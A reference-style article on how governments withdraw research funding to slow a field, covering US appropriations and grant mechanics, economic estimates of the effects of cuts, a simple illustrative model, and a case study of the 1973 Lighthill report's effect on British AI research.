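# Withdrawing government research funding as a means of slowing a field

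## How governments fund research and how they stop

Governments fund a large share of university research, and occasionally one stops funding part of it. The withdrawal can affect a whole field, one technique or a single machine. It is milder than a ban because scientists who lose public money may still continue if a company, a charity or another government funds them, which sometimes happens. Without a new funder, the work shrinks to what people can do without a budget, and the field slows.

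The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of American computing, found that government agencies had provided most of the support for AI research over the preceding three decades, so a change in policy at a few offices could affect much of the field. Companies now pay for the largest AI models, and it is an open question how far a government could still slow that work by withdrawing funding. The main evidence comes from earlier funding withdrawals in AI and other sciences. Interpreting these cases requires some knowledge of how public money reaches laboratories.

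### From the legislature to the laboratory

In the United States, the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under "Appropriations made by Law". An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum in a given year. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch 2023), a guide written for Congress, explains that each appropriation sets an amount, a purpose and a period, all of which bind the agency. Officials may not spend more than the sum or use it for another purpose. With limited exceptions, they may not leave it unspent either, so a president who dislikes a line of research cannot lawfully withhold the money.

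Each agency drafts its own research budget, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revises it, and the president sends the result to Congress as a request. Twelve subcommittees in each chamber then write twelve spending bills. Research money has no single bill of its own and is spread across nine of the twelve, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025). A field with military, medical and civilian sponsors is therefore funded through several bills, and a cut in one leaves the others unchanged.

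A proposed cut to research funding is poor evidence that a cut will happen, because the budget that becomes law can differ greatly from the request. For the 2026 fiscal year, the president asked Congress to cut research money by 41% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and by 55% at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports science more broadly. Congress gave NIH about 1% more than the year before and NSF about 3% less, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 update of the same report.

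Once a spending bill is law, OMB releases the money in portions, usually quarterly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, calls this step apportionment in its budget glossary. The funding agency then commits the money to particular laboratories, and payments follow.

Research funding takes a shorter route in Britain. Parliament votes money to a government department, which passes a block of it to the research councils (public bodies that award grants), and committees of scientists divide up the block.

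The laboratory receives its share through a grant or a contract. Under a contract, the agency buys research it wants on terms it sets, while a grant supports work a scientist has proposed and leaves the scientist more freedom in how to do it. Many government contracts let the agency terminate them whenever it chooses, whereas grants have mostly ended by running out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026), before 2025 NIH usually approved a project for four or five years, funded it twelve months at a time, and renewed most grants to the end, though it had no legal duty to do so. An agency that wants to stop funding a subject can therefore decline to renew each grant at its anniversary, which cuts off most of the money within a year or so without terminating any grant.

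Ending a grant early used to be very rare. NIH did it fewer than six times between 2012 and January 2025, according to a count the Congressional Research Service took from a dissent by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. By April 2026, NIH's parent department had ended 1,392 NIH grants with $539 million still unspent. Congress's auditors concluded in August 2025 that the department had broken the law against withholding appropriated money, although NIH eventually spent its 2025 budget.

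A government can also fund fewer projects without cutting its budget. In 2025 NIH began paying for more of its grants in full at the outset. The share of applications that won a research project grant dropped from 19% to 13%, while total funding stayed about the same. Applications also rose by 13%, which may explain some of the drop.

In May 2026 OMB proposed letting agencies across the government end grants at their own discretion. Mondaq's *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul Of Uniform Guidance* (2026) compares this arrangement with the termination clause in contracts. If OMB adopts the rule, much of the difference between a grant and a contract will disappear.

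### Who picks the projects

A research council chooses by peer review, in which scientists from outside the agency read and rate the proposals. NIH's process is similar: a panel of mostly outside scientists scores each application for merit, an advisory council weighs the scores against the agency's priorities, and the director of one of NIH's institutes makes the final decision.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, called ARPA until 1972), the main early funder of American AI, uses a different system. It runs no laboratories. About 100 programme managers, who generally serve three to five years, oversee roughly $3 billion a year. They devise programmes, choose who will do the work, and end projects that disappoint them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), they may consult peer reviewers but need not, though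 they need their superiors' approval to support or terminate a project.

Cook-Deegan (1997), in *Does NIH Need a DARPA?*, summed up the DARPA model as staff experts deciding how to distribute the money. Cook-Deegan considered conservatism the most serious threat to science under peer review, because safe proposals squeeze out novel ones, but also pointed out that an agency can use both staff selection and peer review. DARPA's own instructions require a scientific review of proposals that answer its open calls.

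How an agency chooses projects still affects how a field loses its money. Under peer review, an unpopular subject tends to lose funding gradually, as individual proposals are rejected, unless somebody in authority steps in. At an agency like DARPA, a new manager with a sceptical director can end a programme quickly, and their successors can revive it just as quickly. A laboratory that depends on one large DARPA contract is probably more vulnerable to cuts than a laboratory with ten small grants, whatever the quality of its science.

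OMB's May 2026 proposal would move American grants away from the research-council pattern. Senior political appointees would have to approve every discretionary award, and peer review would be only advisory (Mondaq, *A New Rulebook for Federal Grantmaking*, 2026).

### Four ways to withdraw the money

The mildest method is a critical review. A funding body asks an expert whether a field deserves its support, then acts on the answer or ignores it. Britain's Science Research Council did this with AI when it commissioned the Lighthill report of 1973. Such a review has no legal force, and the council makes the decision. If it withdraws support, it stops awarding new grants, but the same scientists may apply elsewhere, and the council may change its mind a year later without a vote in Parliament.

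Under a relevance test, the legislature requires an agency to fund only research that serves the agency's own mission, and officials then decide which of their projects pass. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 limited the US Defense Department to funding research with a direct and apparent relationship to a military function. A project that fails the test loses only that agency's funding, and any other agency with the budget may take it on. How much research stops depends a good deal on the officials, who may apply the test more strictly than legislators intended because dropping a doubtful project is safer for them than defending it.

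An appropriations rider is a condition in a spending law that forbids using the money for a named purpose. (GAO notes that people also use the word for any provision not directly related to the spending it accompanies.) Congress imposes riders, and each one normally lapses with the year's spending law unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed the Dickey-Wicker rider, which bars federal money for research that destroys human embryos, every year since 1996.

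A rider can target a single programme. In 2003 Congress used a spending law to limit the money for Total Information Awareness, a DARPA programme that was to search a large database for signs of terrorist plans. According to the Congressional Research Service's account of DARPA, Congress did so because some of its members, the American Civil Liberties Union and others complained that the programme invaded Americans' privacy. Riders can also restrain officials who want to cut funding. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that the stopgap spending law of 2 September 2026 blocks OMB from completing its new grant rules through 11 December.

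Congress can sometimes get agencies to do what it wants without a rider. Its committees publish reports alongside the spending bills, detailing how they want agencies to use the money. These reports are generally not law, but Saturno and Lynch observe that agencies tend to follow them. The statutes may therefore not record the end of a programme.

The last method is to cancel a facility, as Congress did in 1993 with the Superconducting Super Collider, a partly built particle accelerator in Texas. Congress can do this by declining to appropriate the next year's construction money. To take back money it has already granted, it must pass a rescission, which has to become law just as the original grant did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Appropriations Process* (2016). Cancellation stops only one project, and physicists can still pursue the same questions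 on other machines, at home or abroad. But another funder is unlikely to take over an accelerator that costs billions, so this funding may be the hardest of all to replace.

### Defunding and prohibition

None of these methods makes the research illegal. They withdraw only one source of money, whereas a prohibition applies to anyone who does the work, whoever pays for it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* distinguishes a limitation, which caps or denies funds, from a legislative provision, which makes new law or changes existing law. House rules generally keep legislative provisions out of spending bills. A rider that survives the process has the force of law, as Streeter (2007) notes, but it governs only the use of the appropriated money, so it does not restrict a biologist funded by a private donor. Kearl notes in *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996*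 that the rider barred federal funding for embryo experiments but left the experiments themselves lawful.

American budget law penalizes people who mishandle public funds. According to GAO, an official who knowingly commits more than an appropriation allows can be fined up to $5,000, imprisoned for up to two years, or both. The law does not penalize a scientist for doing defunded work with money from another source.

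Research that loses government funding can legally continue, but the researchers still need salaries. The National Research Council put the federal share of university research funding in computer science and electrical engineering at roughly 70% from 1976 onwards, a large share for other sponsors to replace. Companies were also unreliable substitutes. Several started AI research programmes in the 1960s but scaled them back once they realised that commercial uses were many years away. The Council argued that the benefits of fundamental research are usually too distant and uncertain for a firm, and that a firm that does pay for it can seldom keep the results from its competitors.

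Research that loses government funding remains legal, but the loss may work almost like a ban for some years if private sponsors have no reason to step in. If sponsors expect to profit from the research, losing government funding may hardly slow it.

### Why governments cut

The simplest motive for withdrawing research funding is to save money, which was a major reason for cancelling the Super Collider. Doubts about results led to the Lighthill report. The Mansfield Amendment owed much to a fear of military influence over university science, and Dickey-Wicker to a moral objection to destroying embryos. Fear of harm has also led American officials to pause funding for experiments that might make viruses more dangerous. In practice, governments act from a mix of motives. The stated reasons for the changes at NIH since 2025 have included savings, efficiency and a closer fit with the administration's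 policy objectives.

In several of these cases, slower progress was a side effect of the cut, not its purpose. A senator who wanted the Pentagon out of university laboratories could be content for NSF to fund the same experiments, and someone trying to reduce government spending had no reason to object if a physicist found a private donor. These cases are therefore hard to use as evidence about cuts meant to slow a field, because the people who sought them had little reason to stop other funders from filling the gap or to measure what happened when none did.

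Whether a funding ban satisfies people with moral objections depends on what they want. It fully satisfies a voter who does not want taxes spent on destroying embryos, but does much less for one who wants the destruction to end. When people fear harm, they usually want the work slowed or stopped, and a funding cut does this badly wherever private money is available, because a dangerous virus is just as dangerous when a foundation pays for the experiment.

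## How a funding cut slows a field, and by how much

A field usually keeps going for a while after a government stops funding it, because scientists spend what is left of their grants and publish the work they have already done. Junior staff often leave first, the number of papers falls a couple of years later, and any effect on medicines or the wider economy can take a decade or more to appear.

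### From lost grants to lost results

A cut may barely affect a scientist whose five-year grant has just begun, but it leaves a colleague whose grant is about to expire with nowhere to apply. Babina, He and colleagues found this pattern in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, where all the effects of cuts came from researchers who had won no recent award when the cut arrived. They used records from 22 American research universities from 2001 to 2017, which list every person paid from every research grant, and identified 61 federal programmes in narrow fields that lost at least 40% of their money in a single year and later got it back. They compared about 1,300 people who had drawn most of their funding from these programmes with about 16,700 people whose programmes had escaped large cuts. It matters that the cuts were temporary, because a field that soon regains its money probably did not lose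 it for lack of good ideas.

Programme budgets fell by about half on average and returned to their old level in less than three years. The researchers' spending from federal grants fell by about 28% and stayed down long after that. Some researchers could presumably wait and reapply, but in other teams the graduate students moved to different projects or the leader sought money from industry.

Even a very short gap can drive people out. Tham, Staudt and Perlman (2024) studied laboratories whose NIH grants came up for renewal and whose money arrived more than 30 days late. Where the laboratory had only one such grant, its staff became 40% likelier to have no job in the United States, and the difference lasted at least five years. Trainees suffered most. Laboratories with several grants showed no such effect, presumably because they could pay people from another grant in the meantime. Since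 the money did arrive in these cases, this is the best evidence that restoring a budget does not bring back the people who left. (Some of them may have found work abroad, which would hurt American science more than it hurt the field.)

Students who never join are harder to count. A doctorate commonly takes five years or more, so if a laboratory admits nobody this year, the field will have fewer independent researchers about a decade from now. A later budget increase can pay for new students, but they will still need years of training. A field also can't easily recruit from neighbouring fields. Babina and colleagues cite earlier work in the health sciences which found that money has rather little effect on researchers' choice of direction.

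A funding cut takes longer to show in a laboratory's equipment, because the laboratory can put off buying a new instrument and use the old one for years. A new budget can undo the damage if someone who knows how to run the instrument is still there. A large facility is harder to restore because its builders disperse and its site decays.

Other funders may take the cut as a judgement that the field is unpromising and leave too, or they may step in to support good scientists who are suddenly available. Babina and colleagues found that private funding rose after federal cuts. But many of those cuts seem to have come from budget shortfalls unrelated to the science, so companies had little reason to take them as a warning. A critical review is a public judgement of a field's worth, so it could plausibly deter funders who would not be put off by a budget shortfall.

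Publications fall later. At the universities that Babina and colleagues studied, the decline began in the second or third year after the cut.

### A simple model

A small model can put rough numbers on the chain. It is this reference's own device and comes from no published study. It uses four quantities:

- *s*, the funding share, is the part of the field's money that came from the funder before the cut.
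- *c* is the part of that share which the funder withdraws.
- *r* is the part of the loss that other funders replace.
- *e* is the elasticity of output, the percentage change in research output that follows a one per cent change in funding.

The money that remains, as a fraction of the old total, is

f = 1 − s × c × (1 − r)

and output, as a fraction of its old level, is f raised to the power e. If e is below one, output falls by less than funding does, as one would expect if committees drop the weakest projects first.

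In a hypothetical field, the government provides 80% of the funding (s = 0.8) and withdraws half of its support (c = 0.5), so the field loses 40% of its money. Companies and charities replace a quarter of that loss (r = 0.25), which leaves funding at 70% of its original level (f = 0.7). With an elasticity of 0.6, output falls to 0.7 to the power 0.6, or about 0.81 of its original level. The field produces about 19% less each year, and work that would have taken ten years takes about 12.4.

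Changing one number at a time shows how much each matters.

| Invented case | Money left (f) | Fall in output | Time for ten years' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.70 | 19% | 12.4 years |
| Nobody replaces the loss (r = 0) | 0.60 | 26% | 13.6 years |
| Government withdraws everything (c = 1) | 0.40 | 42% | 17.3 years |
| Output falls in step with money (e = 1) | 0.70 | 30% | 14.3 years |
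| Government paid only a tenth (s = 0.1) | 0.96 | 2% | 10.2 years |

The government's share of a field's funding limits how much a cut can slow the field. If a government provides a tenth of the funding, halving its support would delay ten years of work by only about three months.

The model overstates how quickly a field recovers. Under the model, if the cut in the first example lasted only three years, the field would lose about seven months of progress and then return immediately to its old speed. The careers that Tham and colleagues followed suggest that recovery would take longer, since people who left during a gap of a few months were still missing years later. The formula also leaves out the possibility that, if a whole cohort of students goes elsewhere, the field loses the people who would have trained the next cohort.

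Using an elasticity also assumes that a funder can buy research in any quantity. If a field loses half its money and the elasticity is 0.6, it keeps about two-thirds of its output. That may be reasonable for a field of 500 small laboratories, but an unfinished accelerator produces no physics. The Super Collider produced none because it was cancelled before it was finished.

Finally, the model places the loss in the same year as the cut, but the drop in papers comes two or three years later, and the loss of drugs and industrial products can come decades later. By then, nobody may connect the missing product with the grant that ended.

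### What economists have measured

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known estimate of what public research funding produces. Such estimates are difficult because governments tend to fund science that is already promising, so funding and results rise together even if the funding has no effect. Azoulay and colleagues worked around this problem by using NIH's funding rules. Each NIH institute ranks its applications by score and funds them in order until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are of nearly equal quality, so a research area that happens to have more of them above it receives extra money by luck. The economists compared areas that received this extra money with areas that did not, counting the patents that companies later took out.

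An extra $10 million for a research area led to about 2.7 more company patents, or one for every two to three grants, with a margin of error from about zero to a little over five patents. The estimated elasticity is 0.44, and other versions of the calculation, some of which count only patents that cite NIH-funded papers, give figures up to 0.87. This implies that a 10% funding cut would reduce an area's related patents by very roughly 4% to 9%.

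These elasticities measure the response to NIH's money alone, whereas *e* is the response to all the money in a field, so they can't be put directly into the model as *e*. For a small cut that no other funder replaces, the response to one funder's money is *e* multiplied by that funder's share. NIH paid for 28% of American medical research in 2008, so an elasticity of 0.44 would imply an *e* of about 1.6. This may mean that an NIH dollar leads to more later patents than an average dollar. It may also mean that 28% is the wrong share to use, since most NIH money goes to basic research, where companies probably pay for a much smaller share.

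The lags in the same data are long. After ten years, only 20% of the grants NIH awarded between 1980 and 1985 had produced research relevant to a patent. For grants from the early 1990s, the figure was on course to reach almost 40%. Even after twenty years, fewer than 5% of grants had led to a paper cited in a patent on an approved drug. About half of the patents resulting from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. A government that defunds one subject will therefore probably slow others unintentionally.

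Babina and colleagues measured the effects of cuts directly. Researchers in the affected fields had about 14% less money in total and published about 15% fewer papers, which implies an elasticity near one. Basic research papers fell further, by 26%, and the losses were concentrated in the more cited papers and the more prominent journals. The chance that a researcher would found or join a new high-technology company fell by about 80%. These figures need some caution because the universities were leading ones, the publication data cover only biomedicine, and the year-by-year estimates for papers are noisy. Sudden increases in funding had roughly the opposite effects, though those estimates were even noisier. This gives some support to using studies of extra money, such as the NIH one, to predict the effect of cuts.

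Azoulay, Matt Clancy and two other economists considered a larger cut in *Science* in 2025, asking what would have happened if NIH had been 40% smaller. They treated the bottom 40% of grants from 1980 to 2007, by peer-review score, as the ones a smaller agency would have refused (Clancy, *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*). They then looked for links between those grants and the patents on 557 drugs approved from 2000 to 2023 (Good Science Project, *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?*, 2025). More than half of the drugs had such a link, according to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*.

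A link shows only that a drug's inventors built on the research or at least knew of it, and they might have developed the same drug without it. Another funder might also have paid for some of the refused projects. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that an agency can cut its lowest-ranked 40% and lose only unproductive work.

Results from one agency may not hold for government research as a whole, as Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) therefore studied the entire American economy in *The Returns to Government R&D*. They reviewed the major changes in research appropriations since the Second World War at five agencies (the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, NIH and NSF), selected the changes that were largely unexpected and not obviously connected to the state of the economy, and traced what followed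 between 1948 and 2021.

An increase in non-military appropriations that raised the government's accumulated stock of research by 1% raised business productivity by about 0.2%, but the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. Patents, doctorates in science and engineering and the number of working researchers also rose. Part of the productivity gain probably came from new schools, roads and power systems that state and local governments built in the same years. After allowing for those, Fieldhouse and Mertens put the return on non-military research at 140% to 210%. They found little sign that military research had a lasting effect on productivity within 15 years, perhaps because much of it is secret or goes into developing particular products.

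These returns are for a whole economy, so they cannot be used to estimate how much a cut would delay a given result in a given field. They do show that the harm from a cut can take a long time to appear, since a legislature could cut non-military research and see no clear change in productivity for two presidential terms.

For the same reason, nobody can yet say what the American cuts of 2025 and 2026 did to scientific output. *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, puts the number of NIH grants reportedly terminated by May 2025 at more than 2,100, worth about $9.5 billion. The Congressional Research Service's later figures are much lower, but its dollar total covers only unspent money, and NIH may have restored some of the grants in between. If the timing Babina and colleagues found holds, fewer papers would appear from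 about 2027.

Cutler and Glaeser (2025), in *Cutting the NIH*, project that the NIH cuts then under discussion would cost $8 trillion. The projection depends on assumptions about how research improves health, and Congress has since refused the deep cut to NIH's budget that the president requested for 2026.

### Whether public money displaces private money

In 2004 the US government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million. According to Babina and colleagues, one reason was that companies were funding more university research. This reason holds only if private money can replace public money, and the size of *r* in the model also depends on whether it can.

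Public funding crowds out private funding when companies spend less because the government is already paying. A cut would then bring company money back, and the field might hardly slow. Public funding crowds in private funding when it produces discoveries worth developing, which lead companies to spend more. A cut then drives away some private money too, so *r* is negative and the field loses more than the government withdrew.

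A grant may displace company research, either by subsidising work a company would have done anyway or by helping a competitor into the market, which reduces what the company can earn from its own research. Azoulay and colleagues tested for this by counting all company patents in areas scientifically close to the NIH-funded work, including patents that cited none of it. If NIH money had only displaced company research, the total would not have changed. It rose by about 3.2 patents for every extra $10 million of NIH funding, compared with 2.5 when they counted only patents that cited NIH-funded papers. Some displacement may still have happened, but the gains outweighed it.

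Fieldhouse and Mertens found slight crowding in across the economy. Private research spending rose slightly after an increase in non-military appropriations. It rose more after an increase in military appropriations, but that gain then reversed. The evidence on military funding is mixed, since Fieldhouse and Mertens also cite a study of several rich countries by Moretti and colleagues (2025) in which defence research raised both private research and productivity.

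Most of the federal money that university researchers lost was not replaced. In fields that had any private funding, researchers' private money rose by 29% after a federal cut. But federal money made up about 80% of these researchers' funding and private money about 13%, so a 28% fall in federal money removed about 22% of the total, and a 29% rise in private money restored about 4%. On that arithmetic, private sponsors replaced about a sixth of the loss. Total funding fell by 14%, which implies that all sources together replaced over a third. The two estimates do not match because they are averages over different groups.

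The findings are compatible. A company may take on a good laboratory that has just lost its grant, even while companies in general do less research because universities are producing fewer discoveries for them to use. The first effect appears within a few years and the second over a decade or more, so a study that follows researchers for five years will mostly measure the first.

Federal grants usually leave scientists free to publish their results or start a business with them, whereas industry contracts tend to give the sponsor broad rights to the results. After the federal cuts, researchers became about twice as likely to be named on a patent in a given year, though the extra patents were cited less and had narrower influence. Of the patents that went to companies, more than 40% went to the company that had funded the research. A field that replaces federal grants with industry contracts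 may therefore lose less research than its publication record suggests, because some of the work continues under contract but is not published.

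## A critical review: the Lighthill report in Britain, 1973

A critical review has no legal force, so it has to work by persuading the people who award grants. At Britain's Science Research Council (SRC), the boards and committees that considered AI proposals would reject more of them if given a reason to doubt the subject. The mathematician James Lighthill gave them that reason in a report that the council requested in 1971 and published in 1973.

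Martin Lam, a former civil servant, described how one opinion can sway a whole committee. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Lam (1990) recalled sitting on an official research board and on a jury in the same period. The members of both were well-meaning but often at a loss, and they were grateful when somebody voiced a firm view, which the others then sharpened and adopted. Lam thought Lighthill's report provided such a view of AI. It most influenced the great majority who had not read it and knew only that it was unfavourable. Without the report, Lam supposed, the scientific establishment would have kept making rather random decisions about AI. Some proposals would then have been approved, but a borderline proposal has a poor chance once every committee leans against the field.

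### How the council came to ask

The council's doubts centred on Edinburgh. Donald Michie, who had worked with the wartime codebreakers at Bletchley Park, started a small AI group there in 1963. In 1966 a large SRC grant paid for a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, which Michie set up with Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist, and Richard Gregory, a psychologist. According to *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024), Edinburgh was then one of only a few places in the world working on AI, along with Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon.

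The founders disagreed about the department's purpose. Michie wanted to find design principles for intelligent robots, while Longuet-Higgins and Gregory wanted to use computers to understand the human mind. Gregory left in 1970. Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that the remaining staff then argued over who should do the administrative work and who could use the computers. Howe (2007), who led the university's AI department for nearly twenty years, writes in his history *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* that news of the quarrels reached the SRC, which responded by asking for a review of the field.

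Money was also an issue, because the council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and both Edinburgh and Sussex were pressing for expensive American computers. Bushell adds that the council worried whether British AI was producing the results researchers had promised.

In September 1971 the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill for a "considered appreciation" of AI. The request, quoted in *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Sir (Michael) James Lighthill* (Harper and Powell, 2009), covered the subject's achievements, promise and needs, and also "its practitioners".

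Lighthill was a Cambridge professor known for his work on fluid flow. He had once run the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory with 8,000 staff, but had never worked on AI. His survey appeared early in 1973 as part of the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which also contains replies by four other scientists. Lighthill presented the survey as the personal view of a lay person who had spent two months on the subject. His expenses for 39 days' work came to £491.40.

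That last detail comes from Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), which is based on Lighthill's private papers. Agar found that the council had given Lighthill a "preliminary steer" before he wrote his apparently independent report. Agar also argues that the central criticism was Lighthill's own, because Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Both can be true, since a council that doubted the value of basic AI research may well have chosen a reviewer likely to agree.

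The steer matters for judging what the report caused. If the council already had doubts about AI, it might have cut funding without the report, though probably more slowly and with less support from other scientists. The usual account is that one critic turned the establishment against a promising field.

### Lighthill's argument

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by purpose. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print, recognise speech or assemble products. Category C was the use of computers to study the central nervous system, for example by modelling part of the visual cortex or the way people understand language. Lighthill thought both had clear aims and had made respectable progress, though less than their researchers had hoped.

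Category B was supposed to connect them. Lighthill let the letter stand for "bridge" and also for "building robots", and he counted as a robot any device or program that imitates a human ability without doing a useful job. A chess program was therefore a robot. (Michie had drawn a similar map of the field, with a bridge in the middle, for a report to the SRC in the 1960s. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken the idea from it, directly or indirectly.)

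As Lighthill defined category B, it had no practical use and no biological subject, so it could justify its cost only by supplying ideas to categories A and C. He objected to it because he saw little sign that it had done so. Without that link between A and C, he saw no single field of AI to support. He thought automation (category A) belonged with control engineering and computing, and models of the brain (category C) belonged with psychology and neurobiology. He predicted that category B would lose prestige and then funding, even where nobody had fully examined its scientific claims.

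Lighthill also made a technical argument about the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves problems by searching has to try sequences of steps, and if it has *n* choices at each of *r* steps, there are *n* to the power *r* sequences. With 30 choices at each step, looking six steps ahead means checking 729 million sequences, and every further step multiplies the number by 30. A computer ten times as fast could not look even one step further in the same time. Lighthill expected the same difficulty in any program that had to draw on a large store of knowledge, because the number of ways to combine facts grows much faster than the number of facts.

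Programs avoided the combinatorial explosion only when people gave them a lot of knowledge about the problem. DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings, worked well because its designers had studied the chemistry in detail. Chess programs relied on human judgements of what makes a position good, and the best of them still played only as well as a county club player. Lighthill concluded from such cases that AI could succeed in narrow areas, but that a general-purpose program was as remote as ever.

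Meanwhile, ordinary engineering was doing well. Lighthill's example was an automatic landing system for aircraft that used classical control methods and outperformed human pilots.

Lighthill took the most care over an apparent counterexample to his argument, a program written by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT. It could discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table, carry out instructions about them and ask about any that were ambiguous. Lighthill admired it greatly. But even a slow conversation about a few blocks required a large computer and very sophisticated programming, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending the method to a much wider subject.

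### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, thought the B should stand for "basic". In his reply, he argued that the central work in AI had its own aim of finding out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour. He credited this work with most of the field's new concepts and with the programming languages researchers in categories A and C were using. In his view, those two categories would run short of ideas and trained people if the council stopped paying for it.

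John McCarthy of Stanford University, a leading American researcher, made much the same objection in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that Lighthill's scheme left no room for the main scientific work of AI, the study of problem solving as a subject in itself. Finding a good chess move, for example, seems to require looking ahead, whether the player is a person or a computer. McCarthy also pointed out that an automatic landing system has radio signals to guide it and a cleared runway, while landing on a dirt strip with cows on it would need AI.

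McCarthy's answer on the combinatorial explosion is hard to fault. AI researchers had known about the problem from the beginning, and they used the word "heuristic" for any device that reduces it. Sutherland observed that nobody could yet know how far such devices could go. Looking back in 1990, Lam thought that Lighthill had underestimated both clever programming and the falling cost of computing. By then one commercial program used between 20,000 and 30,000 rules to configure computer systems. But it did only that one job, and Lam considered Lighthill more right than wrong overall, chiefly because the successes had come in narrow fields.

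Michie attacked how Lighthill had conducted the review. Lighthill had read the leading American researchers but had not asked for their opinions, and Michie implied that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see the robots. Michie also compared a robot to a wind tunnel, which engineers build to test theories of flight. He argued that describing AI research as building robots was like describing aerodynamics as building wind tunnels.

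These are strong replies, but AI researchers disagreed about how good the field's work was. Sutherland, who defended basic AI, also wrote that Britain had little first-class work in it and that much of the British research was about seven years behind the main American laboratories. He advised against immediately spending a large sum, such as £1 million, and preferred to send young researchers to America, buy a suitable computer and support the few people of proven ability for five to seven years. Michie disputed this assessment of British work. McCarthy called AI "only moderately successful" and complained of papers that announced what a program had done without explaining how.

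Two of the four scientists who replied in the council's volume mostly agreed with Lighthill. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thought the term "artificial intelligence" so misleading that people might do well to forget it, but he warned that refusing support to everything under that name would be disastrous. Longuet-Higgins, who had helped found Michie's department, valued AI mainly for what it could reveal about human thought, and in his reply he proposed the name "cognitive science" for that work.

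Lighthill had remarked that scientists who depend on military agencies commonly avoid public disagreement, hoping to get more money for everyone. The British researchers disagreed in print, in a volume their funder had commissioned. This was probably good for the scientific argument, but it must have made it easier to cut the subject's funding.

### What Britain lost

The council omitted Lighthill's comments on particular British groups from the published version, which contains no costed recommendations. Readers therefore cannot tell from it which projects he wanted to end.

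The size of the cut is also uncertain. Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, and Howe describes a decade-long loss of confidence among British academics, but neither gives the council's spending before and after the report. Howe thinks confidence also fell in the United States, but by less.

The clearest figure is for jobs at Edinburgh's Department of Artificial Intelligence, which had only four academic staff by 1979, according to Williams and colleagues. They describe the years after the report as lean. But the figure overstates the damage. It leaves out Michie, who had worked in a separate unit since 1974. Two other researchers, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, moved to the university's computer science department in 1979 and could continue their research there. Without a comparable count from before 1973, it is unclear how much the department had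 shrunk.

The record at Edinburgh does not support the common claim that the report destroyed British AI. The university held its own inquiry, which in 1974 recommended that AI research should continue, and it replaced the divided school with a single department and a separate unit for Michie. The department began teaching undergraduates in 1974, which gave it a purpose that did not depend on research grants. Until 1976, researchers kept working on Freddy II, a robot of the kind Lighthill had criticised, which used a camera to find the parts of a toy in a heap and then assembled them. In 1977 David Warren and colleagues published a compiler for Prolog, a programming language based on logic, which helped bring the language into wide use. The compiler ran on the DECsystem-10, the American computer that Michie had asked for in his reply to Lighthill.

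At least one researcher who left Edinburgh kept working in the field. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex in 1974 and worked on computer vision. He also supervised Geoffrey Hinton's 1977 Edinburgh doctorate, on how a program can find the most consistent interpretation of a picture.

British AI seems to have survived the report at a reduced size, with no major new programme for about ten years. The loss also includes the work that a growing field would have done, which cannot be observed. Sutherland had asked for plenty of studentships because Britain had too few trained people, and a decade of low confidence is unlikely to have increased their number.

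Lighthill later claimed that he had done Edinburgh a service. In a letter of November 1982, which Agar quotes, he wrote that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", and he noted that Michie had moved to the sidelines. He was partly right, because the quarrels had been a problem and the new department did good work. But he was defending his own record, and the university had already reorganised its AI research once before he was asked to write the report. Needham, who had largely agreed with him in 1973, was less satisfied with the outcome. A month before Lighthill's letter, Needham and a colleague had recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

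A government that defunds a field mostly affects its own country's place in it, and even a complete halt in Britain would have slowed AI very little worldwide. Michie put the American effort at no less than twenty times the British one, which would make Britain's share less than 5% of the two countries' combined effort. If all British work had stopped and nobody had replaced it, the model in the previous section, with an elasticity of 0.6, implies that combined output would have fallen by about 3%.

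### How the money came back

The SRC's successor returned to the subject in September 1982 at a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", programs that combine a computer's reasoning with knowledge supplied by human experts. It accepted the meeting's findings, which became part of the Alvey Programme, a national effort in advanced information technology that began in 1983 and funded joint projects between companies and universities.

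The British government restored funding mainly because Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project, a plan for a new kind of computer built around logic programming, and it did not want to fall behind. Commercial interest also helped, since some companies had begun to use expert systems, which give advice in a specialised field by applying rules taken from human experts. These systems were close to the practical, narrow work that Lighthill had favoured, so the government could fund the field again without anyone having to decide that he had been wrong about general intelligence.

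According to Howe, the Prolog system that the Edinburgh department developed during its years of reduced funding strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project. A small group that kept working through the cut thus contributed to the foreign competition that later led Britain to fund AI again.

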